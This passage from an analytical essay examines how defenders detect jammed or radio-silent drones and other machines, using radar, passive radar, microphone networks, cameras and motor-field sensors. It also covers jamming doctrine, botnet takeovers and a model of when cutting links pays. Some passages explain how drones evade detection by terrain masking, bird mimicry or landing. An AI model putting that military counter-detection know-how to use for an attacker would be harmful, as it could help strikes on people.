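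The drone in the earlier example transmitted 100 milliwatts, and its signal reached a receiver 5 km away at −94 dBm. Its radar cross-section might be 0.01 square metres, which is reasonable for a small quadcopter. If it went silent, a radar using the same frequency and equally simple antennas would have to transmit about 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three nuclear reactors, to get an echo of that strength from the same distance.

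Real radars make up the difference by using narrow beams and adding up many echoes. At this frequency, an antenna about 1.6 metres across concentrates the energy a thousandfold. It provides the same gain when receiving the echo, so 3 kilowatts is enough. Adding up a thousand echoes reduces the power needed to 3 watts. But a beam that narrow has to point in more than 50 directions to cover the horizon once, and it needs time in each to collect echoes.

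The fourth power also has an advantage for the defender, because making a drone less reflective doesn't hide it very well. An object that reflects a hundredth as much is detectable at

$$\sqrt[4]{0.01}\approx 0.32$$

or 32% of the range. A radar that detects a light aircraft of 1 square metre at 20 km would detect the small drone at about 6.3 km. Turning a transmitter down to a hundredth of its power works much better, since it cuts a listener's range to 10%.

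A defender who switches from passive listening to radar starts transmitting. In the example, the 3-watt radar beam is about 30,000 times as strong when it reaches the drone as the drone's own signal was at the defender's receiver. Even in radio silence, a drone with a simple warning receiver could detect the radar from well outside the radar's range, then turn away or drop behind cover.

### Radar on the front line

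Ukrainian soldiers have used radar to detect fibre-optic drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s mobile radars outwit Russia’s jam-proof fiber-optic drones in latest interception* describes a video released by Robert Brovdi, commander of the Madiar's Birds regiment. A mobile radar detected a Russian drone carrying an anti-tank warhead, and a Ukrainian drone kept on alert intercepted it. The regiment chose which interception to publish, so the video shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

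Brovdi called for mobile radars every 2 to 4 km along the front, with drone crews beside them. That would take 25 to 50 radars per 100 km. The spacing also suggests each radar is useful out to only 1 or 2 km, although Brovdi gave no measured range. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers 2 km in two minutes, and in that time a crew has to launch an interceptor and steer it to the target.

Terrain can shorten the warning further. Fibre-optic drones can follow the ground at heights of 20 to 50 metres, according to *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, a late-2025 report by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. If a radar antenna stands 3 metres high and a row of 15-metre trees grows 200 metres in front of it, the trees hide a drone flying at 50 metres until it is about 780 metres away. A drone flying at 20 metres stays hidden until it is 280 metres away, or 17 seconds' flight. A taller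 mast would let the radar detect the drone sooner, but more power would not.

Even when a small object does produce an echo, the radar has to distinguish it from a bird. One method uses the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of a wave reflected by something moving:

$$\Delta f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

The tip of a 22 cm propeller turning at 6,000 revolutions a minute moves at about 69 metres a second. On a 5.85 GHz radar, this shifts the echo by up to 2,700 Hz, while the body of a drone flying at 15 metres a second shifts it by less than 600 Hz. No part of a bird moves as fast as the propeller tip. *Neurosymbolic-AI Based Identification and Geolocation of Micro-UASs* (Edirisinghe, Haputhanthri and Herath, 2026) combines a 5.85 GHz radar that measures this rotation with a second radar at 77 to 80 GHz. By the standard formula, a sweep across that 3 GHz range can separate objects whose distances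 from the radar differ by 5 cm.

### The drone that passed for a bird

The Doppler method relies on detecting propellers, which some drones don't have. The O1, a small surveillance drone made by the American company Ornadyne, is shaped like a crow and flaps its wings. Ornadyne flew it on 17 September 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, during a recurring exercise called "Game of Drones". *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that it evaded sensors made by other private companies. An Air Force photo caption from the event credits the O1 with fooling modern radars by imitating a bird's flight profile.

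Armen Arakelyan, one of Ornadyne's founders, said that people and counter-drone systems can mistake the flapping-wing O1 drone for a bird. The radar may well have received an echo and discarded it. Arakelyan also said that flapping wings are much quieter than propellers, which would make the drone harder to find with microphones.

The test is weak evidence of how often such a drone would succeed. The main claims come from its maker and the military organisations that ran the event. *'Game of Drones' highlights Edwards Air Force Base* (Kaneshiro, 2026) describes the July exercise in the same series as a way to bring vendors and officials together to assess new equipment, which is closer to a demonstration than a controlled trial. A flapping drone of this size also probably can't carry much explosive.

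Turning off a radar's bird filter would stop it from rejecting drones as birds, but it would also give the crew many more false alarms. If a radar tracks 1,000 birds a day and the filter wrongly passes 1% of them, the crew gets 10 false alarms. Without the filter, it gets 1,000 and has to find any drone among them. A radio sensor could immediately pick out a drone that was sending video, since birds don't transmit. If the drone is silent, that method fails, and radar can't easily replace it.

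### Radar that borrows other people's transmitters

Passive radar uses the reflections of existing broadcast or mobile-phone signals. The receiver picks up each signal directly from the transmitter and again, slightly later, after it has bounced off the drone. The delay shows how much longer the second path was, which places the drone somewhere on an ellipse on the map, with the transmitter and receiver as its foci. A second transmitter gives another ellipse, and further measurements or a directional antenna show which of the points where the ellipses cross is the drone's position. With a television channel 8 MHz wide, the receiver can distinguish paths that differ in length by about 37 metres.

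The hard part is noticing the echo next to the direct signal. If the television mast is far away and the drone is a distance $d$ from the receiver, the direct signal is stronger by a factor of about

$$\frac{4\pi d^2}{\sigma}.$$

For the small drone at 3 km, this is about 11 billion. The receiver has to subtract the direct signal almost perfectly. It then has to search what remains for faint copies with the right delay and Doppler shift, though birds and cars produce such copies too.

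BAE Systems, a British arms company, announced a portable passive radar in November 2026. The radar, which Szondy (2026) calls a "ghost radar" in *New 'ghost radar' sees without being seen*, uses television, radio and mobile signals. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *UK passive radar hunts drones without transmitting a single signal* that it fits in an ordinary SUV and costs a tenth of the usual price. Brombach (2026) adds in *Ny radar kan oppdage droner i det skjulte* ("New radar can detect drones covertly") that BAE also intends it for built-up areas. But *BAE推出便携式‘幽灵雷达’，可车载部署追踪无人机* (2026), an AI-written news item from DoNews, reports that BAE had not published the radar's range, accuracy or price. If that is right, nobody outside the company can check the cost claim or judge how many of these radars a city would need.

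A passive radar transmits nothing, so a drone's warning receiver has nothing to detect. It relies on signals from other transmitters, so it doesn't work where there are no suitable ones, or where hills and buildings keep their signals from reaching a low-flying drone. A defender who shuts down the mobile network to stop drones that use it also removes signals that a passive radar needs to detect silent drones. Jamming the mobile bands could also blind the radar's receiver. The radar could still use television signals, provided the masts have power.

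### What microphones can hear

Armies located aircraft by sound before they had radar. Zhang (2026), in *“听”见无人机* ("Hearing drones"), an article in the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily, reports that the best system of the First World War, designed by the French physicist Jean Perrin, could measure bearings to within 2 or 3 degrees and had a range of 7 to 8 km. Radar replaced such devices in the Second World War. Acoustic detection has returned because small drones fly low, where radar works badly, and their propellers always make noise.

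Much of that noise comes from blades passing through the air. Its basic frequency is the number of blades times the revolutions per second, so a two-bladed propeller at 6,000 revolutions a minute produces 200 Hz and a series of higher tones. Heavier drones sound deeper because they turn larger propellers more slowly. Software can use these differences to detect a drone and guess its type.

A single microphone can detect a nearby drone. An array of several can also find the drone's direction from the differences in when its sound reaches each microphone, as radio direction finders do with radio signals. The array strengthens sound from one direction and weakens the rest by delaying the recordings to line them up and adding them.

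The main weakness of microphones is their short range. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s fiber-optic drones dodge jamming* puts the limit for most at about 100 metres, beyond which they have trouble distinguishing a small drone from background noise. Fibre-optic drones are somewhat louder than others of their size because they have to lift a spool of cable.

A microphone with a 100-metre range covers

$$\left(\frac{100}{5000}\right)^2=\frac{1}{2500}$$

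of the area of a radio sensor with a 5 km range. Replacing that one sensor would take at least 2,500 microphones, and more in practice because circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. Guarding a line is far cheaper. About 50 microphones, each covering 200 metres, can watch a 10 km line for low-flying drones. At $400 to $1,000 each, the line would cost $20,000 to $50,000 and the full area at least $1 million to $2.5 million. The line gives only one brief chance to detect each drone, however.

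Wind, traffic and speech cause both false alarms and missed drones. For *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026), Ungvári, Braun and colleagues recorded drones in a studio and outdoors, where helicopters, road traffic and strong wind added noise. Outdoors they used four cheap microphones on one circuit board. Their small neural network, which learned which sound patterns to look for, classified single drones and recognised groups better than the older machine-learning methods they compared it with.

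The studio system classifies sound in slices of a tenth of a second, or 864,000 slices a day. If it wrongly reported a drone in one slice out of a thousand, it would produce 864 false alarms a day. Requiring several positive slices in a row removes most random errors but helps less with a motorbike, which can sound like a drone for ten seconds at a time.

### Ukraine's Sky Fortress network

Long-range attack drones are much louder than quadcopters. UNITED24 Media compares the Shahed's sound to a lawnmower's. Zhang reports that FENEK, a Ukrainian microphone array, detects Shahed-type drones at 3 km. For a single microphone to detect a drone from 30 times as far away against the same background noise, the drone would have to emit about 900 times as much sound power, and more to make up for sound absorbed by the air. With an array, the drone can be quieter than that because the array suppresses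 noise.

Ukraine has built Sky Fortress, a national network of simple microphones that report to a central system, to detect such drones and cruise missiles. General James Hecker, then commander of US Air Forces in Europe, put the number of sensors at 9,500 in Aviation Week's *Ukraine Achieving Low-Cost Kills Against Russia's Attack Drones*. It has since grown to 14,000, according to UNITED24 Media. A smaller Ukrainian network, Zvook, covers 5% of the country.

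Spread evenly over Ukraine's roughly 600,000 square kilometres, 14,000 sensors would leave one for every 43 square kilometres. With a range of 3 km they would cover up to two-thirds of the country. With a range of 100 metres they would cover about 440 square kilometres, or less than a tenth of 1%. So Sky Fortress shows that microphones can replace other sensors against Shaheds, but it can't do the same against silent quadcopters. (Its single microphones probably have a shorter range than FENEK's arrays, though a drone crossing the country passes many of them.)

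Published costs for Ukraine's acoustic sensors vary. SOFX, a military news site, gives $400 to $500 per sensor and describes the whole network as cheaper than two Patriot missiles, while UNITED24 Media gives $400 to $1,000. Even at $1,000 each, 14,000 sensors would cost $14 million, but Tom Goffus, a NATO official, puts the price of the system at $54 million in Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*. His figure may include communications, computing and installation, and is still small for a national air-surveillance network.

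The best-known result comes from an attack by 84 drones, of which Ukrainian forces destroyed all but four, according to SOFX. The 95% success rate is for the whole defence, including the gunners and anything else that tracked the drones. It doesn't show how much the microphones contributed, because there is no comparison with a similar attack before the microphone network existed. The defence may also have been unusually successful in this one attack.

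NATO JALLC (2026), the alliance's lessons-learned centre, describes acoustic sensors as hard to detect or jam because they only receive sound, and notes that losing a few does limited damage because replacements are cheap. This is true of the microphones, but the network is more vulnerable because, as Zhang points out, networks of simple sensors depend on good communications between them. If the sensors report over mobile phone networks, shutting those networks down to stop drones could also disable the warning system.

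A drone can also avoid the network by flying higher. At 3 km up, a Shahed would be at the limit of FENEK's range even directly overhead, but it would be in clear view of radar. Sound also takes almost nine seconds to travel 3 km, and a drone flying at 150 km/h moves about 360 metres in that time.

Other countries are buying or building similar systems. Lithuania began deploying a pilot version of Sky Fortress in October 2026. *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Cazalet, 2026) connects the purchase to repeated Russian drone incursions. The Lithuanian version detects radio signals as well as sound, which makes sense now that some Shaheds transmit (Militarnyi, *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System*, 2026). In September, Ushkuynik, the Russian research centre that makes the fibre-optic Vandal drone, announced mass production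 of an acoustic network called Spider.

### Cameras, heat and reflections from the cable

Cameras are cheap, transmit nothing and can show what a drone is carrying. Their range depends on how many pixels cover each degree of view. A camera 3,840 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view shows a 30 cm drone as about 11 pixels across at 100 metres, and as a single pixel at 1 km. If software needs around ten pixels to distinguish a drone from a bird, this camera works only to about 100 metres, which is no better than a microphone's range. A lens that narrows the view to 3 degrees extends the range to about 2 km in clear air, but it covers only a twentieth of the original width, so another sensor has to locate the drone before the camera can be pointed at it.

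In ordinary camera images, fast drones blur, bright sky hides their outlines and darkness removes the contrast. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (Magrini, Berlincioni and colleagues, 2025) surveys event cameras, which avoid many of these problems. Each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes, within millionths of a second, so a still background produces no data and a moving drone stands out. The cameras can handle light levels that differ by a factor of a million and can pick up the regular flicker of propellers. Rain, snow and very low light remain difficult, and the software still has trouble telling drones from birds and insects.

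Thermal cameras detect heat from the motors and don't need daylight. But a small electric drone gives off much less heat than an aircraft with an engine, and warm ground can hide it. The cable of a fibre-optic drone reflects infrared light, and Euromaidan Press describes a proposal to sweep the sky with a spread-out infrared laser and look for the glint with a camera. This wouldn't help find an autonomous drone, which has no cable. Kara Dag, a Ukrainian company, was developing a system that would combine sound and images. These are proposals rather than test results.

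Soldiers often rely on their own eyes to find silent drones. The communications head of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told UNITED24 Media in late 2025 that her unit now moves supplies by day rather than at night or dusk, because drones with thermal cameras are harder to spot and shoot down in the dark. Its pickups carry two people with shotguns, one watching the road ahead and the other the rear. The brigade probably wouldn't have given up the cover of darkness if it had a dependable sensor for silent drones.

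### The magnetic fields of motors

Electric drones give off weak magnetic fields even in radio silence, and they can't stop without shutting off their motors and falling. An electronic controller switches the current to each motor thousands of times a second, and the changing current produces a changing field around the wires. The motors' spinning magnets add to this field. A loop of wire or a coil on a ferrite rod picks up the field, and software looks for the regular patterns a motor produces.

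In October 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab (*Дрон молчит в эфире, но моторы его предают*, "The drone is silent on the air, but its motors betray it") reported a test in which the method was up to 98.5% accurate. The original paper, *ELF Passive Radio Sensing and AI-Perception of Micro-UAS* (Herath, Ganegoda and colleagues, 2026), tested three commercial drones at distances up to 15 metres. The 98.5% is the best outdoor result for detecting whether a drone was present. Accuracy was 83.5% for distinguishing between the three models and no drone, with worse results for the smallest drone. Accuracy at 15 metres may have been lower than 98.5%, because both figures are maximums.

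*From the Dean's Desk*, a publication of Florida International University, where part of the team works, says the system identified which drone was flying with up to 98% accuracy. This confuses the detection result with the identification result. The publication also puts the development cost at a few hundred dollars and mentions talks with industry about extending the range.

Jačionis, Mikučionis and Urbanavičius got somewhat further in easier conditions. In *Electromagnetic Signatures for Drone Detection and Recognition*, they recorded four drone models at maximum distances of 14 to 32 metres, indoors and in an underground space that kept out radio noise. They also calculate that detection could work at up to 100 metres, but they model the wiring as simple rods carrying 20 amps in one direction. In a real drone, three wires run side by side to each motor, and their currents add up to nearly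 zero, so their fields mostly cancel at a distance. The 100-metre figure therefore looks optimistic, especially outdoors.

Jačionis and colleagues also suggest that the fields could identify individual drones, much as wartime listeners recognised individual transmitters. Their two DJI Mini 2s switched current at 76.6 and 76.8 kHz. But the paper gives both 84.2 and 84.4 kHz for its only DJI Air 3S, an equally large difference. A larger test would have to show that each drone keeps its own frequency before a defender could identify drones this way.

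The next table compares the area each range would cover and the warning time it would give against a small drone flying straight at the sensor at 60 km/h.

| Sensor | Range | Area, relative to the radio sensor | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio sensor in the earlier example | 5 km | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Mobile radar, at the widest spacing Brovdi proposed | 2 km | About 1/6 | 2 minutes |
| Ordinary microphone | 100 m | 1/2,500 | 6 seconds |
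| Motor-field sensor, best distance in a quiet space | 32 m | About 1/24,000 | 2 seconds |
| Motor-field sensor, longest distance tested by Herath's team | 15 m | About 1/110,000 | 1 second |

A drone flying at 20 metres could pass directly over the last sensor and stay out of range. For now, motor-field sensors suit gates, tunnels and windows, where a defender knows that a drone must pass close by.

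### Ground robots, buildings and water

Radar is less useful against machines on the ground because the ground also reflects its signal. At 1 km, a beam 2 degrees wide covers a strip 35 metres across. If the radar can separate distances 15 metres apart, each echo includes about 500 square metres of ground. Grassland with a radar cross-section one thousandth of its area would add an echo of about half a square metre. A ground robot might reflect about as much as that patch of grass, while the small quadcopter, parked there, would reflect a fiftieth as much.

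Radars usually filter out the ground by discarding echoes from anything that isn't moving. A truck at 50 km/h still shows up, but a robot moving at walking pace is harder to separate from bushes moving in the wind, and one that stops disappears. Roadside cameras and vibration sensors in the soil can help, but each covers a small area. Ground robots also tend to be quieter than drones because they don't have to keep themselves in the air.

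Drones can exploit the same weakness by landing. The 93rd Brigade's spokeswoman described Russian drones that sit on a road until a vehicle passes, then take off. Some hide under the nets that Ukrainians put up against drones. With its motors off, such a drone makes no propeller noise, has almost no motor field and gradually cools. A radar that filters out still objects will miss it. If the pilot kept the video on to watch the road, a radio link would give the drone away, but a drone controlled by cable doesn't emit that signal. An autonomous drone could wait without transmitting, using its own camera to decide when to take off.

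Indoors, walls block outside radar and cameras, and both echoes and sounds reach a sensor by several paths. The distances are so short that even a perfect sensor may give only a few seconds' warning. But a building has a limited number of entrances, so cameras at the doors cover more of the likely routes than they would in a field, and a motor-field sensor with a 15-metre range can cover a corridor. Lifts, fans and power cables also produce magnetic fields, so the underground tests don't show how well the motor-field sensor would work in an office. Radio detection also works less well indoors, so other sensors have less detection to replace.

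Underwater, radar is almost useless because seawater conducts electricity. The depth in metres at which a radio wave has fallen to 37% of its strength is roughly

$$\delta \approx \frac{250}{\sqrt{f}},$$

with the frequency $f$ in hertz. At 100 MHz that is 2.5 cm, and at 10 kHz it is 2.5 metres. Navies therefore use very low frequencies to reach submarines, and one of the motor-field researchers, Arjuna Madanayake, took the idea from earlier work on underwater signals, according to FIU.

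A submerged vehicle sends no radio signals, jammed or not, unless it trails an antenna at the surface, so jamming takes away little radio detection. Jamming matters more when the vehicle surfaces to report or receive orders. If it stops surfacing, radar and aircraft would also have fewer chances to find it. Defenders find submerged vehicles mainly with sonar. The sound weakens over a one-way trip when they listen for a vehicle's noise, as in radio detection, and over a round trip when they send out a pulse and wait for the echo, as in radar.

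### What a defender gets back

Combining sensors reduces their individual weaknesses, and Ungvári and colleagues call it the generally accepted approach. Suppose a radar detects 80% of silent drones and a row of microphones independently detects 60%. A defender who responds to either catches 92% but also gets the false alarms of both. Waiting for both to agree gives far fewer false alarms but catches only 48%. Real failures aren't independent, since a drone flying low behind trees is hidden from radar and cameras at once. Microphones are a useful addition to radar because they don't need a clear view.

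With enough equipment, a defender can recover much of the information about the aircraft itself that radio sensors provided. Detection suffers most for small, low-flying drones over large areas, where the other sensors have short ranges, and for machines that wait without moving. Microphones and radar can find loud, long-range drones with or without a radio link.

It is much harder to learn about the people or software behind the machine. A radar that picks up a drone soon after take-off can trace its path back to a launch site, though low-flying drones have usually travelled some way before a radar detects them. A fibre-optic cable leads back to the pilot, but it is almost invisible and may run for many kilometres across a front line. Neither method would find the commander of an autonomous machine launched from an empty field.

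These sensors would not have solved the earlier puzzle of the five transmitters either. Radar might have shown three machines moving together, and perhaps the controller, but it could not have shown that the quietest station, 30 km away, gave the orders, or that one machine had changed controllers on the fourth day. Photographs, captured equipment and informants can sometimes reveal such things, but they are slower and depend more on luck.

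| What radio detection gave | What can restore it | What remains missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Active and passive radar, microphones, cameras; motor-field sensors within metres | Machines that wait, hide behind cover or pass for birds |
| Position | Radar, microphone arrays, two or more cameras | Wide coverage of small, low drones at a reasonable cost |
| Type | Cameras at close range, propeller sound, blade echoes, motor fields | Reliable identification at several kilometres |
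| Operator | Sometimes a radar track back to the launch site, or a fibre-optic cable | Operators who are far from the launch site |
| Command structure | No sensor covered here; movements show only which machines travel together | Who gives orders, and when control changes hands |
| Warning | Radar and microphone networks, once the machine is moving | Signs of preparation days before an attack |

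## Ways to keep both control and visibility

Radar and microphones can find some silent machines, but they can't show who gives the orders, so a defender who jams still loses that information. Defenders can avoid some of this loss because they rarely have to choose permanently between jamming and listening. They can listen in the morning and jam in the afternoon, or jam one channel and leave another open. The decision is then which links to cut and when, and armies already have rules for making it.

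### Guarded frequencies

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the doctrine for US forces when several services fight together, makes the staff who plan jamming responsible for weighing intelligence gain/loss with the intelligence staff. They compare what an attack on a signal would achieve with the information that would be lost with the signal. The planners then advise the operations staff on who should have priority.

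In practice, keeping both control and visibility depends largely on a list of frequencies that jammer crews must leave alone. Most of the list protects the force's own radios and international distress channels. The rest are guarded frequencies, which are enemy frequencies that listeners are using as a source of information. The plainest version of the rule is in *EW Estimate and Annex*, an undated US Army course text, which allows crews to jam a guarded frequency only after the commander has weighed the likely gain against the information that would be lost.

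Under the doctrine, each entry on the list applies to a particular time and area, and there should be as few entries as possible. In the U.S. Army's jamming manual, the intelligence staff weigh what jamming would gain against what it would lose and recommend which frequencies to guard. But the head of operations usually has the authority to lift a restriction, so the intelligence staff act as advisers when listening and jamming conflict.

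Parts of the rule favour jamming. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the responsible officer lift a restriction when the benefit of jamming exceeds the "immediate criticality" of the information. In the earlier example of five transmitters, three days of routine calls would have had little immediate criticality, even though they made the changes on the fourth day stand out. Self-protection also overrides every restriction, so a crew with a drone diving at its vehicle can jam whatever it needs to. That is sensible, but on a front where drones attack all day, the exception could cover most of the jamming.

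Weighing one attack against one signal also ignores the chance that the enemy's next drones will be controlled by cable. The doctrine recognises a similar problem with the force's own equipment. Wartime reserve modes are features of equipment, including countermeasures, that an army keeps hidden because an enemy who knew about them could neutralise them. A new jamming technique is a good candidate for a reserve mode, since it probably works best the first time. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, when an enemy system changes, US forces usually consider new tactics first, because changes to software and hardware take longer. If an adversary works the same way, its crews will start changing how they fly to avoid a new jammer well before its engineers replace the radio.

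### Locating first and jamming afterwards

A defender who delays jamming can use the time to find the pilot, who usually moves much less than the drone. By Brown's figures, two bearings taken from 2 km away can locate a transmitter to within 124 metres half the time. If the errors are random, averaging 25 pairs of bearings reduces the 124 metres to about 25, which takes 25 seconds at one pair a second. As with the timing sensors, averaging doesn't remove errors caused by reflections.

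The defender can delay jamming only until the drone is close enough to lock on to its target, because cutting the link after that may not stop the attack. CSIS reported that Ukrainian guidance software could lock on from as far as 2 km away. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes three minutes to get from 5 km away to 2 km, so the defender has about three minutes to listen, and then needs a jammer that reaches 2 km. A small jammer with a 300-metre radius can't reach the drone during those three minutes, so its owner loses nothing by listening, but jamming may no longer work by the time the drone comes within range.

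Finding the pilot is only useful if somebody can reach the position before the pilot leaves. Police might manage that in a city. On a battlefield, the pilot may be 10 km away, behind the front line, and the defender would need artillery or a drone of its own.

Operators can also alternate jamming and listening. For example, a jammer could transmit for 90 milliseconds, pause for 10, and repeat. Brown's example of a consumer control link makes 111 hops a second, so a receiver listening during the pauses would catch about 11 hops a second, which is plenty for tracking the controller. But the drone would receive those hops too, and some drones might stay controllable with them. Live video would suffer more if the jammer can reach the pilot's receiver, because video needs far more data than steering commands.

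Listening between bursts also shows whether the jamming is working. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list feedback on friendly attacks as a use of signals intelligence. A defender who jams continuously has to judge the results by which aircraft crash, and may keep jamming a frequency that the adversary no longer uses.

A defender may have to provoke a silent machine into transmitting. The same doctrine describes stimulating enemy air defences, by radio or by physical means, so that they react and reveal where they are. Something similar might work on a scouting drone that stays silent until it finds something to report. A dummy vehicle parked on an open road could prompt it to send back a picture. If the drone attacks the dummy without transmitting, the defender gets no signal but has at least lost only a dummy in exchange for a drone.

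### Pushing traffic onto monitored channels

The Army training text on the disadvantages of jamming also suggested jamming some radio nets and intercepting the traffic that moves to the others. The same idea applies within a single band. If a radio hops evenly over 80 MHz and the defender's receiver covers only 20 MHz of it, the receiver catches a quarter of the bursts. Some radios avoid channels on which messages keep failing, so jamming the other 60 MHz would push nearly all their bursts into the 20 MHz that the defender can receive.

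Narrowing the band also makes the link easier to cut later. A jammer that has to cover 20 MHz instead of 80 can put four times as much power into each channel, which doubles its range. The defender could listen to the narrowed band for as long as that was useful, and then jam it too.

Leaving part of the band unjammed is technically difficult because a powerful jammer can overwhelm a nearby receiver even on a neighbouring frequency. The adversary's response is a bigger problem. An autonomous machine might carry on in silence after its first few messages fail, in which case jamming three-quarters of the band would have the same effect as jamming all of it. An adversary who notices that one part of the band stays clear could also fill it with staged traffic.

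### Answering in the operator's place

Sometimes a defender can take over a link instead of cutting it. Police and security companies have done this with botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The Kelihos botnet had infected tens of thousands of computers, according to Next TV's *Justice Department Takes Aim at Kelihos Botnet*, and its operator used them, mostly without their owners' knowledge, to steal log-ins, send spam and install ransomware.

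Computers infected by the Kelihos botnet automatically requested instructions from its operator, a weakness the authorities could exploit. In 2017 the US Justice Department obtained court orders to redirect these requests to substitute servers and to block any commands the operator sent to regain control. Seizing one central server would not have been enough, because Kelihos was a peer-to-peer network, in which infected computers pass information to each other. *Kelihos.E Botnet*, by Shadowserver, a security organisation that supplied some of the infrastructure, reports that the operation captured the whole peer-to-peer network and several backup web domains. Spanish police made an arrest in Barcelona.

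Each request also revealed the internet address of the computer that sent it. The authorities recorded these addresses, which gave them a new list of infected computers, and shared them with internet providers so that the owners could be notified. Blocking the traffic instead of redirecting it would also have taken control away from the operator, but the authorities wouldn't have received the requests, and the victims would have been much harder to find.

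In an earlier case, in 2011, the Justice Department seized five control servers and 29 domain names belonging to the Coreflood botnet. It then used a substitute server both to listen to the infected computers and to stop the malicious program from running on them. The botnet shrank by nearly 90% in the United States. The Justice Department attributed the decline to the program's inability to update itself to avoid antivirus software, and to work by the FBI and internet providers to identify and notify victims, which required the infected computers' addresses.

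A takeover doesn't stop the operator from starting again. Dark Reading's *Deja Vu* describes researchers taking over an earlier version of Kelihos, which was itself a rebuilt botnet. They used flaws that let them insert messages into the network, posed as another infected computer, and spread a false list of contacts until all the infected computers were communicating with a server their side controlled. Kelihos still came back, and the 2017 operation targeted a later version.

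To take over a drone, a defender must send it commands that it will accept. Encryption that only hides the contents of messages makes this harder, but authentication rules it out. An authenticated link attaches a check code to each command, and only someone with the secret key can compute the right code. Even a short code of 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values. A defender sending 100 forged commands a second would need about 16 months, on average, to get one accepted by luck, and a small drone's battery lasts well under an hour.

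If a drone authenticates commands properly, a defender needs the key or a software flaw to control it. The key might come from a captured drone, a captured controller or a seized server. If every drone in a fleet uses the same key, one capture could let the defender command all of them, so a careful designer gives each its own. Replaying a recorded "return home" command also works on a drone that doesn't check for repeats. An adversary can fix most of these weaknesses, and a defender can't count on finding one in time.

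A machine that keeps radio silence but still receives orders is a partial exception. The defender could in principle take it over by sending false orders. Because the machine wouldn't reply, a successful takeover would give the defender control without revealing the machine's location. A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to take over.

### How much harm does cutting have to prevent?

A small model shows when cutting is worth the lost detection. Time passes in equal periods, which could be minutes or months. A linked machine does harm $h$ in each period, and at the end of each period the defender has a chance $p$ of finding and stopping it. The machine survives $k$ periods with probability $(1-p)^k$, so its total expected harm is

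$$h + h(1-p) + h(1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{h}{p}.$$

If the defender cuts the link, the machine goes silent. It now does only $r$ times as much harm per period, but the defender's chance of stopping it falls to $q$. The total becomes $rh/q$, and cutting pays only if

$$\frac{rh}{q} < \frac{h}{p}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r < \frac{q}{p}.$$

If $p = 0.30$ and $q = 0.06$ (invented figures), a linked machine lasts a little over three periods on average and a silent one nearly 17. The ratio $q/p$ is 0.2, so jamming lowers total harm only if it removes more than 80% of the harm per period. Jamming that halves the harm would look like a success in any single period, but the machine would do two and a half times as much harm in total.

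Better sensors that detect silent machines would make cutting their radio links easier to justify. If new radars raised $q$ to 0.15, cutting the links would be justified if it removed more than half of the harm.

So far every machine transmits until the defender cuts its link. Now suppose a share $s$ of them keep radio silence by choice but still receive orders, as the Japanese carriers did. Each does $0.8h$ per period, a little less than a linked machine because it can't report what it finds, and the defender stops it with chance $q$. Jamming cuts these machines off from their orders without making them any harder to detect, because they were already silent.

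Let $r = 0.4$ for any machine without a working link. If the defender leaves all the links alone, the average harm per machine is

$$(1-s)\frac{h}{0.30} + s\,\frac{0.8h}{0.06} \approx (3.33 + 10s)\,h.$$

If the defender cuts them all, it is $0.4h/0.06$, or about $6.67h$, regardless of $s$. Cutting is therefore better for the defender when $s$ exceeds one third.

If the silent machines receive their orders on a separate frequency, a defender can jam that frequency and leave the two-way links open.

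| Share already silent | Leave all links | Cut all links | Jam only the silent machines' orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.3h | 6.7h | 3.3h |
| 20% | 5.3h | 6.7h | 4.0h |
| One third | 6.7h | 6.7h | 4.4h |
| 50% | 8.3h | 6.7h | 5.0h |
| 80% | 11.3h | 6.7h | 6.0h |

With these numbers, selective jamming is at least as good as either blunt choice in every row, and it helps most when the mixture is fairly even. But the defender has to know which frequency carries the orders, and finding that out requires listening.

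Timing matters too. The totals above add up harm until the defender has stopped every machine, but soldiers crossing a field care only about the next few minutes. Over $T$ periods, a linked machine's expected harm is

$$h\,\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p},$$

and the formula for a silent machine is the same with $rh$ and $q$. With $r = 0.4$ and no machines silent by choice, cutting comes out ahead for any stretch of up to 10 periods and behind for anything longer. The same jamming can be right for an assault and wrong for a campaign.

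When the harm comes at the end, the model also supports locating the machines before jamming them. Suppose 100 linked machines spend five periods getting into position without doing any harm, and then all attack. The defender has three plans.

| Plan | Machines left to attack | Harm, in full-strength attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listen throughout | 17 | 17 |
| Cut the links at the start | 73 | 29 |
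| Listen for five periods, then cut | 17 | 7 |

The third plan does much better than the others because the defender keeps the better chance of finding machines while they are harmless, then weakens the remaining ones just as they attack. This requires knowing when the attack will start. If the defender cuts communications one period too late, the result is the same as under the first plan.

The model leaves a lot out. It values information about a machine only for helping to stop that machine, so discovering who commands the network counts for nothing. It assumes that no new machines arrive and that the adversary never redesigns the old ones. It also assumes that every machine is equally easy to find, whereas in practice the defender would find the careless ones first and the survivors would be harder to find. It has all machines go silent when cut off, although some would transmit more.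 It also adds up harm as if one disaster were the same as many small losses.

The value of $r$ is especially uncertain. It can exceed 1, since good guidance software may hit more often than a pilot and nobody can call off a mistaken attack. In that case, cutting increases the harm even in the short run. $p$ is the chance of stopping a machine, not just of detecting it, so a defender who hears every drone but has nothing to stop them with has a low $p$. If $p$ is no higher than $q$, any reduction in harm makes cutting worthwhile.

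### Machines that have to announce themselves

A law can require machines to broadcast their identity, so a defender doesn't have to rely on the signals an adversary needs to send. The US Remote ID rules already require this of civilian drones. The broadcast doesn't depend on the control link, so a drone that has lost contact with its pilot can keep broadcasting its location, and a defender can receive the signal as long as the jammer isn't drowning it out.

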